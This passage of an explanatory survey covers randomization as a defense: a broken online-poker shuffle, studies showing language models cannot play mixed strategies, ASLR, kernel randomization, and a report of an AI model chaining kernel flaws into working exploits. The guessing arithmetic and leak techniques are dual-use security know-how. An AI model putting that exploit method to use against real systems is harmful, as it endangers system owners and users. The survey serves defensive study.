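| The server's clock, roughly | 200,000 | 17.6 | 0.0006 |

Arkin and colleagues say an ordinary computer of the time could search 2 million seeds a minute, so searching 200,000 would take about six seconds. Once they had found one seed, they knew the server's clock to within a few seconds and could identify later shuffles in less than a second. A cheater with their program would know everybody's cards and who would win after the first round of betting.

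Even a perfect equilibrium strategy is no protection against a player who can see every bluff.

Reliable Software Technologies' *Randomness in shuffling on-line* estimates that more than $100,000 changed hands every day on the four most popular poker sites. ASF changed its code after the researchers reported the problem, though they had not examined the new version when they published.

The shuffle was also statistically flawed. The code could swap each card with almost any position in the deck, including positions it had already processed. With three cards, swapping each with any of the three positions gives $3^3=27$ equally likely sequences of swaps but only six possible orders. Since 27 isn't divisible by six, three of the orders come up five times in 27 and the others four times. Swapping each card only with itself or a later one makes all the orders equally likely.

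A skilled player could have made some money from this bias over many hands. The larger problem was that anyone who found the seed would know every card, and fixing the bias alone would not have changed that.

### What it takes to be unpredictable

The generator itself has to be *cryptographic*, meaning that nobody who sees its outputs can feasibly work out its state or guess the next output better than chance. One common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key and outputs the results. A few outputs may still fit only one key, as three digits fit only one state of the toy generator, but for a good cipher no known method finds the key much faster than trying them all. With a 128-bit key, a computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about $10^{19}$ years.

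This takes more computing than one multiplication and one addition. The difference is trivial for a card game, which needs only 51 random choices per shuffle. It can matter in a scientific simulation that uses billions of numbers, but nobody is trying to guess those numbers, so a simpler generator will do.

The seed must also be secret and come from something the attacker can't guess. A longer seed doesn't help if the program computes it from the clock. Even a 256-bit seed made from the milliseconds since midnight has only about 26 bits of entropy.

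Arkin and colleagues recommended a 64-bit seed from a hardware device that measures physical noise. They argued that the shuffle doesn't need 226 bits, because players will only see a tiny fraction of the possible orders. With 64 truly random bits and a new seed for every hand, about 59 billion shuffles would fit the five known cards, so a cheater couldn't identify the right one however fast his computer was. Someone who has seen more cards could narrow it down further. Modern systems use longer seeds because the extra bits require almost no extra resources.

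Buying and monitoring a hardware generator costs more than producing the bits. The owner has to monitor it because a physical source can wear out or jam without any obvious sign. Nevada's guidance includes a question for makers of mechanical generators about how they check the results in real time. The reader from the lottery industry said that the American and Canadian regulators he knew required outside sources of randomness, though some other readers of Schneier's post thought that gambling rules might forbid them, because a maker has to prove the odds.

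Even a cryptographic generator is predictable to someone who copies its state from the machine's memory. A well-designed generator therefore keeps mixing in fresh entropy, so that a stolen state soon becomes useless, and replaces its key after use, so that the thief can't reconstruct earlier results. Schneier recommended Fortuna, which does both. But the owner can then no longer replay a disputed game from one stored seed, so he has to record the results separately and protect those records.

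### Reading the cards

None of this helps if the opponent can see the result of the random draw. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) alleges that most of the players at the table in illegal poker games in New York and elsewhere were working together, and that since at least 2019 they used wireless technology to read the cards in each hand and shared the information. ABC News' *Charges announced in gambling probe tied to NBA player, coaches* (2025) quotes the prosecutor, Joseph Nocella, as saying that the organizers used rigged shuffling machines and X-ray equipment that could read cards lying face down.

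Prosecutors put the losses at more than $7 million, including $1.8 million from one man, according to The East Hampton Star (2025). Greater Long Island reports that five of the defendants allegedly arranged a robbery at gunpoint to steal one of the machines.

If the allegations are true, the cheaters didn't need to predict the shuffle. The victims would have lost even if the cards had been in a perfectly random order, just as a randomized memory layout stops protecting a program that leaks its addresses. Instead of a better random number generator, the victims needed a shuffling machine that the other players couldn't tamper with and a table that couldn't be used to read face-down cards.

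## Language models asked to choose at random

A language model's choices can be easy to predict when it is asked to choose at random, even though it writes by drawing each word at random from the likely candidates. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a coin flip 200 times, and it answered heads 85 percent of the time. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78 percent of calls. When they ruled out 42, it picked 37 about half the time.

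A model may fail to play a mixed strategy because it chose the wrong probabilities, which calls for a better calculation, or because it didn't act on the right ones, which calls for a way to choose at random. A penalty kicker has the second problem if he knows the equilibrium mix but still shoots to the same side every time.

### Why random words don't make random decisions

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software draws one with probability

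$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The number $T$ is the *temperature*. A low temperature favors the tokens with the highest scores, and a high one evens out the chances. (PROTECT's model of a careless attacker uses the same formula, with $\lambda$ in place of $1/T$.)

If there are only two possible answers and their scores differ by $d$, the odds between them at temperature $T$ are $e^{d/T}$ to 1. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 0.85 gives a 70/30 split. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70 percent and B with probability 30 percent, but they measured a gap of 14.75. With that gap, B should come up about once in 2.5 million answers, and all 200 answers they collected were A. Even at a temperature of 2, the highest the service allows, B would come up about once in 1,600 answers. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17.

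With the two probabilities swapped, all 200 answers were B. The model used the instruction only to identify the more likely answer, which it gave every time.

Further training seems to make models worse at matching requested frequencies. Jang and colleagues tested the copies of OLMo-2 that its developers released from each stage of training. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between requested and actual frequencies, so 0 is a perfect match. The error was 0.24 after the initial training on text and rose to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over three further stages that taught the model to follow instructions and give preferred answers.

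Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, attribute this gap to reinforcement learning on questions that have one correct answer. That may be part of the cause, but Jang and colleagues found a similar gap in a Mistral model whose developers say its training had no such stage.

### Following stated probabilities

The simplest test of whether a model can follow a mixed strategy is to tell it the probabilities. Yang and Zhang asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the given probability was 49 percent, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Raising the temperature of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2 made almost no difference.

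Foster ran a similar test on six newer models. Three of them, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, have published weights, so Foster could run them locally and control the temperature. The other three were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The prompt gave two letters and the probability of each. Foster used nine probability settings, from 1 to 99 percent, and started a new conversation for every decision.

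When the models reasoned before answering, they almost always chose the likelier letter. Haiku, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 did so in every reply where the probabilities were unequal, Luna in all but 6 of 960, and Nemotron in all but 46 of 3,840. On average, their frequencies missed the nine targets by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points. Always choosing the likelier letter explains most of that error, since a model that did so and split the 50/50 case evenly would miss by 15.4 points.

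Reasoning didn't help. Qwen3.8 missed by 9.1 points when it answered immediately and by 18.4 points when it reasoned first. This is probably because random sampling changes the wording of the reasoning but rarely its conclusion, which determines the answer.

Raising the temperature did not fix the problem either. Going from 0.25 to 1 cut the error of Qwen3.8's immediate answers from 17.6 to 9.1 points, but 1.25 was no better than 1. Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter at any temperature up to 1.5, and at 2 a fifth of its replies were unusable.

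The failure is more severe in some cases than in others. In Jang and colleagues' tests of other models, GPT-5.4 gave its more frequent answer 77 percent of the time when the target was 70 percent, which is fairly close. But the same model chose one of three options 94.5 percent of the time when the target was 50 percent.

### Right proportions in a predictable order

A model that can see its earlier choices can correct its proportions. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row with a record of its previous ones. In the 50/50 case, five of the six models chose the named letter between 49 and 55 percent of the time. They did this by switching letters between consecutive decisions 80 to 99 percent of the time, so an opponent who always bet on a switch would usually have been right. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, compared with about 12 expected from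 a fair coin.

Yang and Zhang saw the same kind of correction when they asked for several answers in one reply. With a target of 48 or 49 percent, the first answer was almost always "0" and the second was usually "1". Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for lists of 20 answers. The proportions were right, but the order was nearly the same every time, so someone who had seen one list could have predicted most of the next.

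*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) shows how much a player can lose this way. Copies of a model played 50 rounds of matching pennies, in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. The prompt gave the 50/50 equilibrium and listed all earlier rounds. At a temperature of 0, where the software always takes the token with the highest score, two copies of Llama 3 70B alternated between heads and tails in step. Each chose heads exactly half the time, but the player who wanted to match won all 50 rounds. The losing copy never changed its play, even though the full record was in its prompt.

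No choice can be random at a temperature of 0, but the three larger models also alternated at high rates at 0.7. Foster cites an earlier version of this paper as evidence that models settle on one action almost exclusively. In the revised version, only the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, drifted toward a single action.

A model can also fail while following a sound method. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to make up a random number between 0 and 1 and to answer A if it was below 0.7. The numbers were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so GPT-4o always answered A.

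### Choosing the probabilities

To test whether models can find the right mix themselves, Foster used *asymmetric matching pennies*. Row wants to match Column, and Column wants to avoid a match. The table gives their prizes as multiples of a base prize (Row's comes first):

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Row plays Top | $k$, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

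Suppose Row plays Top with probability $p$. Column then earns $p+2(1-p)=2-p$ from Left and $2p+(1-p)=1+p$ from Right. These are equal when

$$2-p=1+p,\qquad p=\tfrac12.$$

If Column plays Left with probability $q$, Row earns $kq+(1-q)$ from Top and $q+2(1-q)$ from Bottom. These are equal when

$$kq+1-q=2-q,\qquad q=\tfrac1k.$$

Raising Row's prize $k$ therefore leaves Row's equilibrium mix at one half. Only Column's mix changes, because Column has to play Left less often to stop Row from always going for the larger prize. A Row player who plays Top more often as $k$ rises is responding to the prize rather than to the opponent.

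At $k=8$, with reasoning and no source of random numbers, all six models played Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. In the earlier experiment that Foster's game comes from, 96 percent of human subjects chose Top.

An opponent who expects this can exploit it. If Row always plays Top at $k=8$, Column can always play Right and earn 2 base prizes per game, up from 1.5 in equilibrium, while Row's earnings fall from 1.875 to 1.

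Foster read 68 randomly selected replies. In every sampled reply from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku, the model worked out an equilibrium mix, nearly always correctly, and then settled on one action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then added, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

That is defensible in a single game. The model was prompted for one choice, with no mention of randomizing, and both actions earn the same against an opponent at equilibrium. It becomes a weakness when many copies of the model face the same situation. Two copies of Gemma 4 playing as Row at $k=8$ with the same prompt chose the same action 99 percent of the time.

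Gemini reasoned inconsistently in the two roles. When it played Row, its reasoning was usually that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. But it chose Right as Column, on the assumption that Row would play Top. Two copies playing each other at $k=8$ would nearly always play Top and Right, which gives Row the smallest prize.

Average frequencies can hide this predictability. At $k=2$, Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so as Row the model played Top exactly half the time, which looks like perfect equilibrium play.

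Yang and Zhang also used a game they call asymmetric matching pennies, but theirs is zero-sum. The model wins 1.50 dollars from its opponent if both choose heads and 1 dollar if both choose tails. If their choices differ, the model loses 1.50 dollars if it chose heads and 1 dollar if it chose tails. By the same method as above, the model should play heads 40 percent of the time. They report that models worked out the right strategy but failed to carry it out, as in Foster's experiment. But in a zero-sum game, changing one player's prize also changes the other's loss, so their design can't show whether a model is responding to its own prize or to its opponent's incentives.

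Models may also find the equilibrium more easily in a famous game because they already know it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated twelve games with arbitrary payoffs, neutral labels and only a mixed equilibrium. None of the four models they tested came near the equilibrium in any game.

### Giving the model a random number generator

Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and with it they could follow stated probabilities almost perfectly. To choose a letter with 25 percent probability, for example, a model would request a number and pick that letter if the number was below 0.25. The average error fell from 15.5–18.7 points to 0.9–3.0 points. Because the samples were finite, even perfect execution would have shown an error of about 1.3 points for the open-weight models and 2.5 for the others.

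The results were much less even in the game, where the tool was optional and the prompt gave no probabilities. The table shows how the model played as Row at $k=8$, where the equilibrium strategy is to play Top 50 percent of the time, and how often it used the tool there. The last two columns give an opponent's average gain across both roles and all values of $k$, as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff.

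| Model | Top, no tool (%) | Top, tool offered (%) | Used the tool (%) | Opponent's gain, no tool (%) | Opponent's gain, tool offered (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0 | 55.0 | 98 | 25.8 | −1.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5 | 58.3 | 80 | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4 | 73.7 | 55 | 21.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9 | 78.1 | 38 | 15.9 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 1 | 24.1 | 11.1 |
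| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9 | 52.8 | 92 | 56.2 | 13.7 |

Gemma 4 used the random number tool in nearly every decision at $k=2$, where the two actions look alike, and hardly ever once the prize made Top attractive. Nemotron used it in most decisions but often with the wrong probabilities. As Column at $k=8$, it played Left 30.6 percent of the time, compared with an equilibrium rate of 12.5 percent. A better generator would help neither model, since the errors came from Gemma 4 not calling the tool and Nemotron misusing its output.

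An opponent could still gain about 4 to 14 percent against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron. The gains against Haiku and Luna were not statistically distinguishable from zero, but this doesn't show that those models were safe. Luna's estimated gain was almost the same as Qwen3.8's, but it came from a quarter as many replies and had a confidence interval of −1.9 to 9.3 percent.

Foster calculated these amounts from recorded replies, not from games against a real opponent. He split the replies to each prompt into two halves, used one half to find the opponent's best fixed action, and scored that action against the other half. This is a fair estimate of what someone could earn after collecting some replies to exactly the same prompt. It doesn't show how quickly an opponent would learn during play, or whether the model would detect this and change its behavior. Real opponents may not see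 the prompt, which would make learning harder, but they may get far more than the 5 or 20 replies used in Foster's calculation.

### Deciding whether to randomize

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, studied the decision to randomize separately, using a game in which two players each have seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, each player enters one unused horse, and the player with the faster horse wins a point. If one player picks horses at random, each of the opponent's horses is equally likely to face any of the seven, so the opponent earns the same number of points on average with any plan. Picking at random is therefore an equilibrium strategy.

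In each round, the software drew a random horse for each model and suggested it. The model only had to accept the suggestion, whereas in Foster's experiment the model had to choose the probabilities and turn a number into an action. Even so, the two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, mostly ignored the suggestions. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed them more often, mainly when the prompt included a statement that random play was the equilibrium.

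Against weaker opponents, the stronger models gave up random play and won more tournaments than they lost. Yang describes this as exploiting predictable opponents. This makes sense for the same reason that a poker player abandons the equilibrium strategy against someone who never bluffs. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a live opponent exploiting a predictable model. But each pair of models played only ten tournaments with each prompt, and the results don't show whether the winners learned their opponents' habits or had better plans from the start.

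### Drawing outside the model

When the owner knows the right probabilities, they can set them in ordinary software and let it draw the action. For Column at $k=8$, a program could draw three random bits and play Left only if all three are 0, which happens one time in eight. Row then earns 1.875 base prizes on average with either action and gains nothing by studying past games. The model can't skip or overrule the draw, which it could do in Foster's experiment. Foster also recommends supplying the probabilities, but leaves it to the model to use the random number generator.

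Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write down the probabilities and a separate program draw from them. The average error on five targets fell from 0.52 to 0.03. The model only had to copy the probabilities from the prompt, so this result shows only that the drawing works. In a harder test, the model estimated how Americans had answered 100 survey questions. Its stated distributions had an average error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 imaginary respondents, one at a time. The lower error is a clear improvement but still large, and estimating survey results is a different skill from finding an equilibrium.

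Yang and Zhang report that models also produce the right frequencies when asked to write and run code for the draw, but they don't publish the data. Foster's results make the claim plausible. A defense would also need a cryptographic generator with a secret seed, whereas Foster used reproducible seeds suited to an experiment.

It is also safer for the program to draw the action after the model has finished negotiating with the opponent. If the model sees the draw earlier, its messages may give the action away.

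The harder problem is that many real decisions don't come with a payoff table, and a random number generator can't help until someone recognizes that the decision calls for one. In another of Yang and Zhang's tests, a startup chooses between a luxury and an affordable product while a larger rival tries to drive it out of business. The startup earns 10 million dollars if it alone chooses luxury, 15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if the rival makes the same choice. By choosing luxury 60 percent of the time, it can guarantee an average of 6 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead reasoned that the rival would expect the affordable product and block it, so it chose luxury. A rival that followed the same reasoning one step further would also choose luxury and leave the startup with nothing.

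## Memory layouts: address randomization and software diversity

An operating system can defend a program by randomizing where its code and data are kept in memory. This doesn't change what the program does, whereas in poker programs, patrol schedules and trading algorithms the actions themselves are random. The standard form of this defense is *address-space layout randomization* (ASLR), which almost every phone and computer uses.

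### Why an attacker needs addresses

A computer's memory is a row of bytes, each numbered with an address. Programs store some of these addresses in memory as *pointers* to data they will need or code they should run next. Suppose a programmer reserves 64 bytes for a user's name but forgets to check the name's length. A longer name will overwrite whatever follows the reserved space, an error called a *buffer overflow*. If the overwritten bytes held a pointer to code, an attacker can choose the new value and so decide what the program runs next.

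Attackers used to put their own code in the same message and point the program to it. Operating systems now prevent most such attacks with a rule, called W^X, that a program may write to a piece of memory or run code from it, but not both. An attacker can get around the rule by using code already in memory, such as a library function that runs any command it receives, but he has to know where that code is.

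If a program loads at the same addresses on every machine, an attacker can look them up on his own copy. *SoK* (Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, 2014), a survey of software diversity, compares this advantage to economies of scale.

### The first randomized layouts

In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) argued that computers lacked the diversity that makes biological systems robust. They proposed random changes that preserve what a program is supposed to do. As a demonstration, they disrupted a simple buffer overflow attack by varying the amount of memory in each stack frame (the working space of a running function).

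PaX, a project that developed security patches for Linux, introduced ASLR in 2001. Whenever a program starts, PaX shifts each of three areas of memory by a separate random amount: the program's own code and data, the libraries it shares with other programs, and the stack. On 32-bit PCs, the shifts had 16, 16 and 24 bits of entropy. The designers expected most wrong guesses about addresses to crash the program, which would make attacks easy to notice as well as unlikely to succeed.

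PaX's documentation also warns that attacks that need no addresses work as reliably under ASLR as they did before. For example, an overflow might change a neighboring value that records whether the user is an administrator. The documentation adds that the random numbers need not be cryptographically secure if all attackers are remote, because remote attackers can't observe the numbers. Someone with an account on the same machine might be able to observe them, and could then predict later layouts much as the slot-machine group predicted spins.

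Other systems adopted the idea, sometimes with less randomness. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin list 8 bits of randomness, or 256 possible positions, for programs in Windows Vista and 5 bits for the heap, the memory a program requests while it runs.

*Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) describes a poll of 120 security experts on 39 moving-target defenses. Address randomization (ASLR) and instruction-set randomization, which scrambles a program's machine code, came out best on cost and effectiveness. But the poll measured effectiveness only by how much work a defense makes for the attacker.

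### The arithmetic of guessing

With $n$ bits of entropy, there are $2^n$ equally likely layouts. If the layout stays the same after a failed guess, the attacker can cross that guess off and try the next. The right layout is equally likely to be anywhere on his list, so the average number of tries is

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{t=1}^{2^n}t=\frac{2^n+1}{2}\approx 2^{n-1}.$$

If the system draws a new layout after every try, the attacker can't narrow the search by ruling out old guesses. With $n$ bits of entropy, each try succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$, so the attacker needs $2^n$ tries on average. That is only twice as many as against a fixed layout, the same increase that one extra bit of entropy would give. Re-randomizing more than once per try adds nothing, because each try tests only one layout.

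PaX's documentation gives the chance of success within $x$ tries as

$$\frac{x}{2^n}\quad\text{(fixed layout)},\qquad 1-(1-2^{-n})^x\quad\text{(new layout each time)}.$$

With 16 bits of randomness, an attacker who makes 16,384 guesses has a 25 percent chance of finding a fixed layout and a 22 percent chance of finding one that changes after every guess. After 65,536 guesses, the attacker is certain to have found the fixed layout but has only a 63 percent chance of having found the changing one.

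In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) tested this defense by attacking Apache, a widely used web server, running on Linux with PaX. Apache handles requests with worker processes that are copies of one parent. When a wrong guess crashed a worker, the parent replaced it with a copy that had the same layout. The attack used a pointer that the program had left on the stack, so it had to guess only the 16 random bits of the library area and not the stack's 24. In ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, with a range of 29 to 810.

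That is about 150 tries a second. At the same speed, other amounts of entropy would hold out for these average times:

| Bits of entropy | Average tries, fixed layout | Time | Average tries, new layout each time | Time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 128 | 1 second | 256 | 2 seconds |
| 16 | 32,768 | 4 minutes | 65,536 | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 524,288 | 1 hour | 1 million | 2 hours |
| 28 | 134 million | 10 days | 268 million | 20 days |
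| 40 | 550 billion | 115 years | 1.1 trillion | 230 years |

Shacham and colleagues thought that 20 bits was the most a 32-bit system could offer without major changes to how it manages memory.

Their test conditions favored the attacker. Both machines were on the same local network, Apache could run 150 workers at once, and the researchers had added the flaw to Apache themselves, modeling it on a real one in an Oracle product. An attack over the internet would be slower, but even if it took thirty times as long, the average would be under two hours.

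Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit systems to have at least 40 random bits, enough to rule out guessing over a network. In practice, 64-bit Linux has commonly used 28 bits for libraries. At the speed of their attack, guessing 28 bits would take only ten days on average, so time alone doesn't make guessing impossible. Detection is the better protection, because the guesses would cause 134 million crashes on average, which an owner would probably notice.

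This is why PaX's designers recommended pairing ASLR with a program that watches for crashes. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would work. If the monitor shuts the server down after one crash, anyone who can cause a crash can take the site offline. Blocking the sender doesn't help against an attacker who uses each of thousands of hijacked computers only once. Administrators also can't easily tell a harmless crash from an attack. Apache's developers believed for several days that one flaw could do no more than crash 32-bit servers, until someone published a working attack.

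A monitor that reacts to ten crashes in a minute still lets an attacker make nine guesses a minute. At that rate, the attacker needs about two and a half days on average to guess a fixed layout with 16 random bits, and about 28 years to guess one with 28. The monitor therefore barely helps an old 32-bit system, but it could protect a 64-bit one quite well against guessing.

### Different code in every copy

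ASLR moves whole areas of memory, so the distances between things inside an area don't change. A compiler can vary those distances by making some of its usual decisions at random, as Larsen and colleagues describe. For example, it can replace an addition with a negation and a subtraction, reorder instructions that don't depend on one another, or insert instructions that do nothing. Every customer could then download a different version of the same program. Larsen and colleagues say online distribution and cloud computing made this practical.

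The number of possible versions is a poor measure of the protection. A library with 1,000 functions can put them in more than $10^{2567}$ different orders. But an attacker may need to find only one function, and if the functions are all the same size, it can be in only 1,000 places, which is about 10 bits of entropy. Shacham and colleagues estimated that shuffling a library's functions would add 10 to 12 bits to the 16 bits they had broken. They also noted that programs on the same machine share libraries, so any user of that machine could look up the order.

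Murphy, Larsen and colleagues report in *Software Profiling Options and Their Effects on Security Based Diversification* that inserting do-nothing instructions slows programs down, but that developers can recover much of the lost speed by profiling, or measuring how the program spends its time. Other defenses against overflows slow programs very little. Larsen and colleagues report that a *stack canary*, a random value next to a function's return address that the program checks before using the address, often slows programs by less than 1 percent on average.

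Diversity also makes software harder to maintain. Larsen and colleagues list error reports and patches among the unsolved problems, because an address in one customer's crash report may refer to something else in the developer's copy.

### Learning the layout instead of guessing it

An attacker who can read a program's memory doesn't need to guess addresses. Suppose two functions are always 4,000 bytes apart, and a flaw reveals the address of one of them. The attacker can then calculate the address of the other, and of everything else in the same area, so a single leaked pointer reduces 28 bits of entropy to zero. PaX's designers noted from the start that an information leak can make an otherwise improbable attack completely reliable.

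Shuffling a program's functions makes one leaked pointer less useful, because the distances between functions also vary. But Larsen and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker reads the program's code while it runs, follows references from one piece to the next, and builds an exploit for that particular copy. Adding more variation in advance would not help much, because the attacker reads the code after it has been randomized.

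If a server restarts with the same layout after a crash, an attacker may also be able to learn that layout piece by piece. Re-randomizing only doubles the work if a guess is all or nothing, but sometimes the attacker can tell from the server's behavior whether part of a guess was right. Suppose he can test each half of a 28-bit secret separately. If the layout stays the same after a crash, each half takes 8,192 tries on average, for a total of about 16,000. If the layout changes after every crash, he can't keep the half he has found and has to guess all 28 bits at once, which takes 268 million tries on average. Re-randomizing then adds about 14 bits of protection instead of one. Researchers have used piece-by-piece guessing to break high-entropy layouts on servers that replace crashed workers with identical copies.

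### Two variants and no secret

*N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes a defense that doesn't depend on secrecy, so it can't fail through a leak. The defense runs two variants of a server side by side and gives both the same input. One variant uses only the lower half of the available addresses, and the other uses only the upper half. Any particular address is valid in at most one variant, so an attack that relies on it crashes the other. A monitor then stops both before either can change a file or send a reply.

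An attacker who knows everything about both variants can still fail, because the same input has to work on both at once. With a rotating pool of models, an attack only has to work on the model that answers.

The drawback is that the server does all its computing twice. Cox and colleagues measured this with Apache. They also tested variants that tag each instruction and check the tag before running the instruction, which detects code an attacker has inserted.

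| | Ordinary Apache | Two variants, separate addresses | Two variants, tagged instructions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Response time, light load (ms) | 2.35 | 2.77 | 3.02 |
| Data served, light load (MB/s) | 2.36 | 2.04 | 1.80 |
| Response time, full load (ms) | 17.65 | 34.20 | 48.30 |
| Data served, full load (MB/s) | 9.70 | 5.06 | 3.55 |

With separate addresses, a lightly loaded server took only about 18 percent longer to respond, because the processor had previously spent much of its time waiting for the network. At full load the processor had no idle time, and the server delivered 48 percent less data. Processors with many cores can run the variants in parallel, but the owner still pays for twice the computing.

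The guarantee covers only attacks that affect the variants differently. An overflow that changes neighboring data without using a fixed address has the same effect on both, so the monitor does not detect it. Programs that do several things at once may also do them in a slightly different order in each variant and set off false alarms. An attacker can still force restarts, though Cox and colleagues consider it a success to turn a break-in into an outage.

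Adding more kinds of variation to the same two variants can open them to attack, even when each technique is safe on its own. *Composition Challenges for Automated Software Diversity* (Davis, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) gives examples.

### Randomizing the kernel

The *kernel* is the core of an operating system and can access all of the machine's memory. Linux also randomizes the kernel's location, a defense called kernel address-space layout randomization (KASLR). Many attacks on the kernel are local, meaning the attacker already runs an ordinary program on the machine, such as a malicious app, and wants full control.

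Guessing an address is much harder in the kernel because a wrong guess often crashes the whole machine. *When Good Kernel Defenses Go Bad* (Maar, Giner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Linux on 64-bit PCs starts its map of physical memory at a multiple of 1 GB within a 64 TB range. The map therefore has at most 65,536 possible positions, or 16 bits of randomness, which is no more than PaX gave libraries in 2001. But if every wrong guess forces a one-minute restart, an attacker would need about 45 days of continuous crashes on average.

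An attacker can avoid the crashes by timing the processor. The processor stores recently used address translations in a small, fast memory, and slight differences in speed reveal which ones are there. Maar and colleagues examined 127 kernel defenses and found that three of them make these measurements precise enough to locate individual objects in the kernel. Locating them took between 0.3 and 17.8 seconds on recent Intel processors, with almost no false positives on an idle machine and about 7 percent on a busy one.

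Such an attacker still needs a separate flaw to change the kernel's memory. Even so, Maar and colleagues argue that one of the three defenses, which places kernel stacks in a separately mapped region, makes the system less secure overall.

In November 2025, Google Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities, reported that Linux always starts its map of physical memory at the same address on 64-bit Arm processors, which most phones use. The map needs room to grow because owners can add memory to a running system. Android kernels have only 512 GB of addresses in total, so Linux puts the map as low as possible. Project Zero says that developers could have kept both randomization and the ability to add memory, but decided it wasn't worth the engineering work.

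Google's Pixel phones also load the kernel at the same physical address every time they start, so the kernel's data has two addresses, one random and one that anyone can calculate in advance. The random address gives no protection against attackers who can use the fixed one. They can't run code through the fixed address, but they can read and change data, which Project Zero notes is often all an attacker wants.

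Many other phones load the kernel at a random physical address, but the fixed map still helps an attacker. Project Zero restarted a Samsung S23 100 times and each time ran a program that requested about 5 GB of memory. The program received some of the same physical pages all 100 times, so an attacker could put data there and know its kernel address in advance. The attack would probably be less reliable on a phone that has been running for a while. Project Zero reported the fixed map to the Linux developers and the fixed loading address to the Pixel team, but both groups consider the behavior intended.

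### Friction and hard barriers

Knowing how much protection randomization gives is more important now that language models can find and exploit software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported the results when Anthropic had its model search widely used software for flaws and write attacks that exploit them.

As a local attacker on Linux, Mythos Preview gained full control from an ordinary account in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws. In one case it used the first flaw to find the kernel's layout and the others to give the user full rights. It also found a place where, by design, the kernel exposes one of its own addresses to ordinary programs. It found many memory flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into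 a working remote attack.

Mythos Preview succeeded remotely on FreeBSD, another operating system. It found a 17-year-old overflow in a file-sharing service that runs inside the kernel and, without further human help, wrote an attack that gives anyone on the internet full control of a vulnerable server. FreeBSD doesn't randomize its kernel's address, so Mythos Preview didn't need a leaked address to locate the code its attack used.

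This contrast suggests that kernel randomization helps against remote attackers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of randomization. Carlini and colleagues credit Linux's defenses as a whole, and the flawed FreeBSD function also had no stack canary, because the compiler setting added canaries only to functions with character arrays and this one used an integer array. A better experiment would give the model the same remote flaw with randomization on and off.

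Carlini and colleagues distinguish "hard barriers" from defenses that mainly make an attack tedious. The latter may become much weaker because a language model can work through tedious steps quickly and at large scale. They count kernel randomization, along with W^X, among the hard barriers and expect it to remain important.

Google Project Zero is more skeptical of kernel address randomization (KASLR). Three years before its report on Arm, it wrote that KASLR was probably no longer effective against local attackers on PCs, and it still warns against relying on it to prevent exploitation. But it also criticizes developers who have given up on KASLR, because it complicates attacks and still matters against remote attackers. Project Zero says that neither it nor Google's threat intelligence group has yet seen criminals or spies use a hardware timing attack to bypass KASLR on Android.

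The two assessments differ mainly on local attackers, where the evidence favors Project Zero's. An attacker who can write to the kernel's memory but not read it can't tell what he is overwriting, so randomization might be called a hard barrier. But he can look for another flaw that reveals the layout, and language models speed up that tedious search. Mythos Preview attempted local attacks based on 40 known Linux flaws and succeeded with more than half. One attack that required several steps took less than a day and cost less than $2,000.

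The need for a leak mostly just slows down a local attacker with such a model. It may still stop a remote attacker, who has far fewer ways to read anything from the kernel.

### Memory tagging in hardware

Randomization leaves the memory error in place and only hides the information an attacker needs to exploit it. *Memory tagging* lets the processor catch many of these errors as they happen. In Arm's version, each 16-byte block of memory has a 4-bit tag, and so does each pointer. When a program uses a pointer, the processor compares the two tags and can stop the program if they differ. The tags need storage equal to about 3 percent of the memory they protect.

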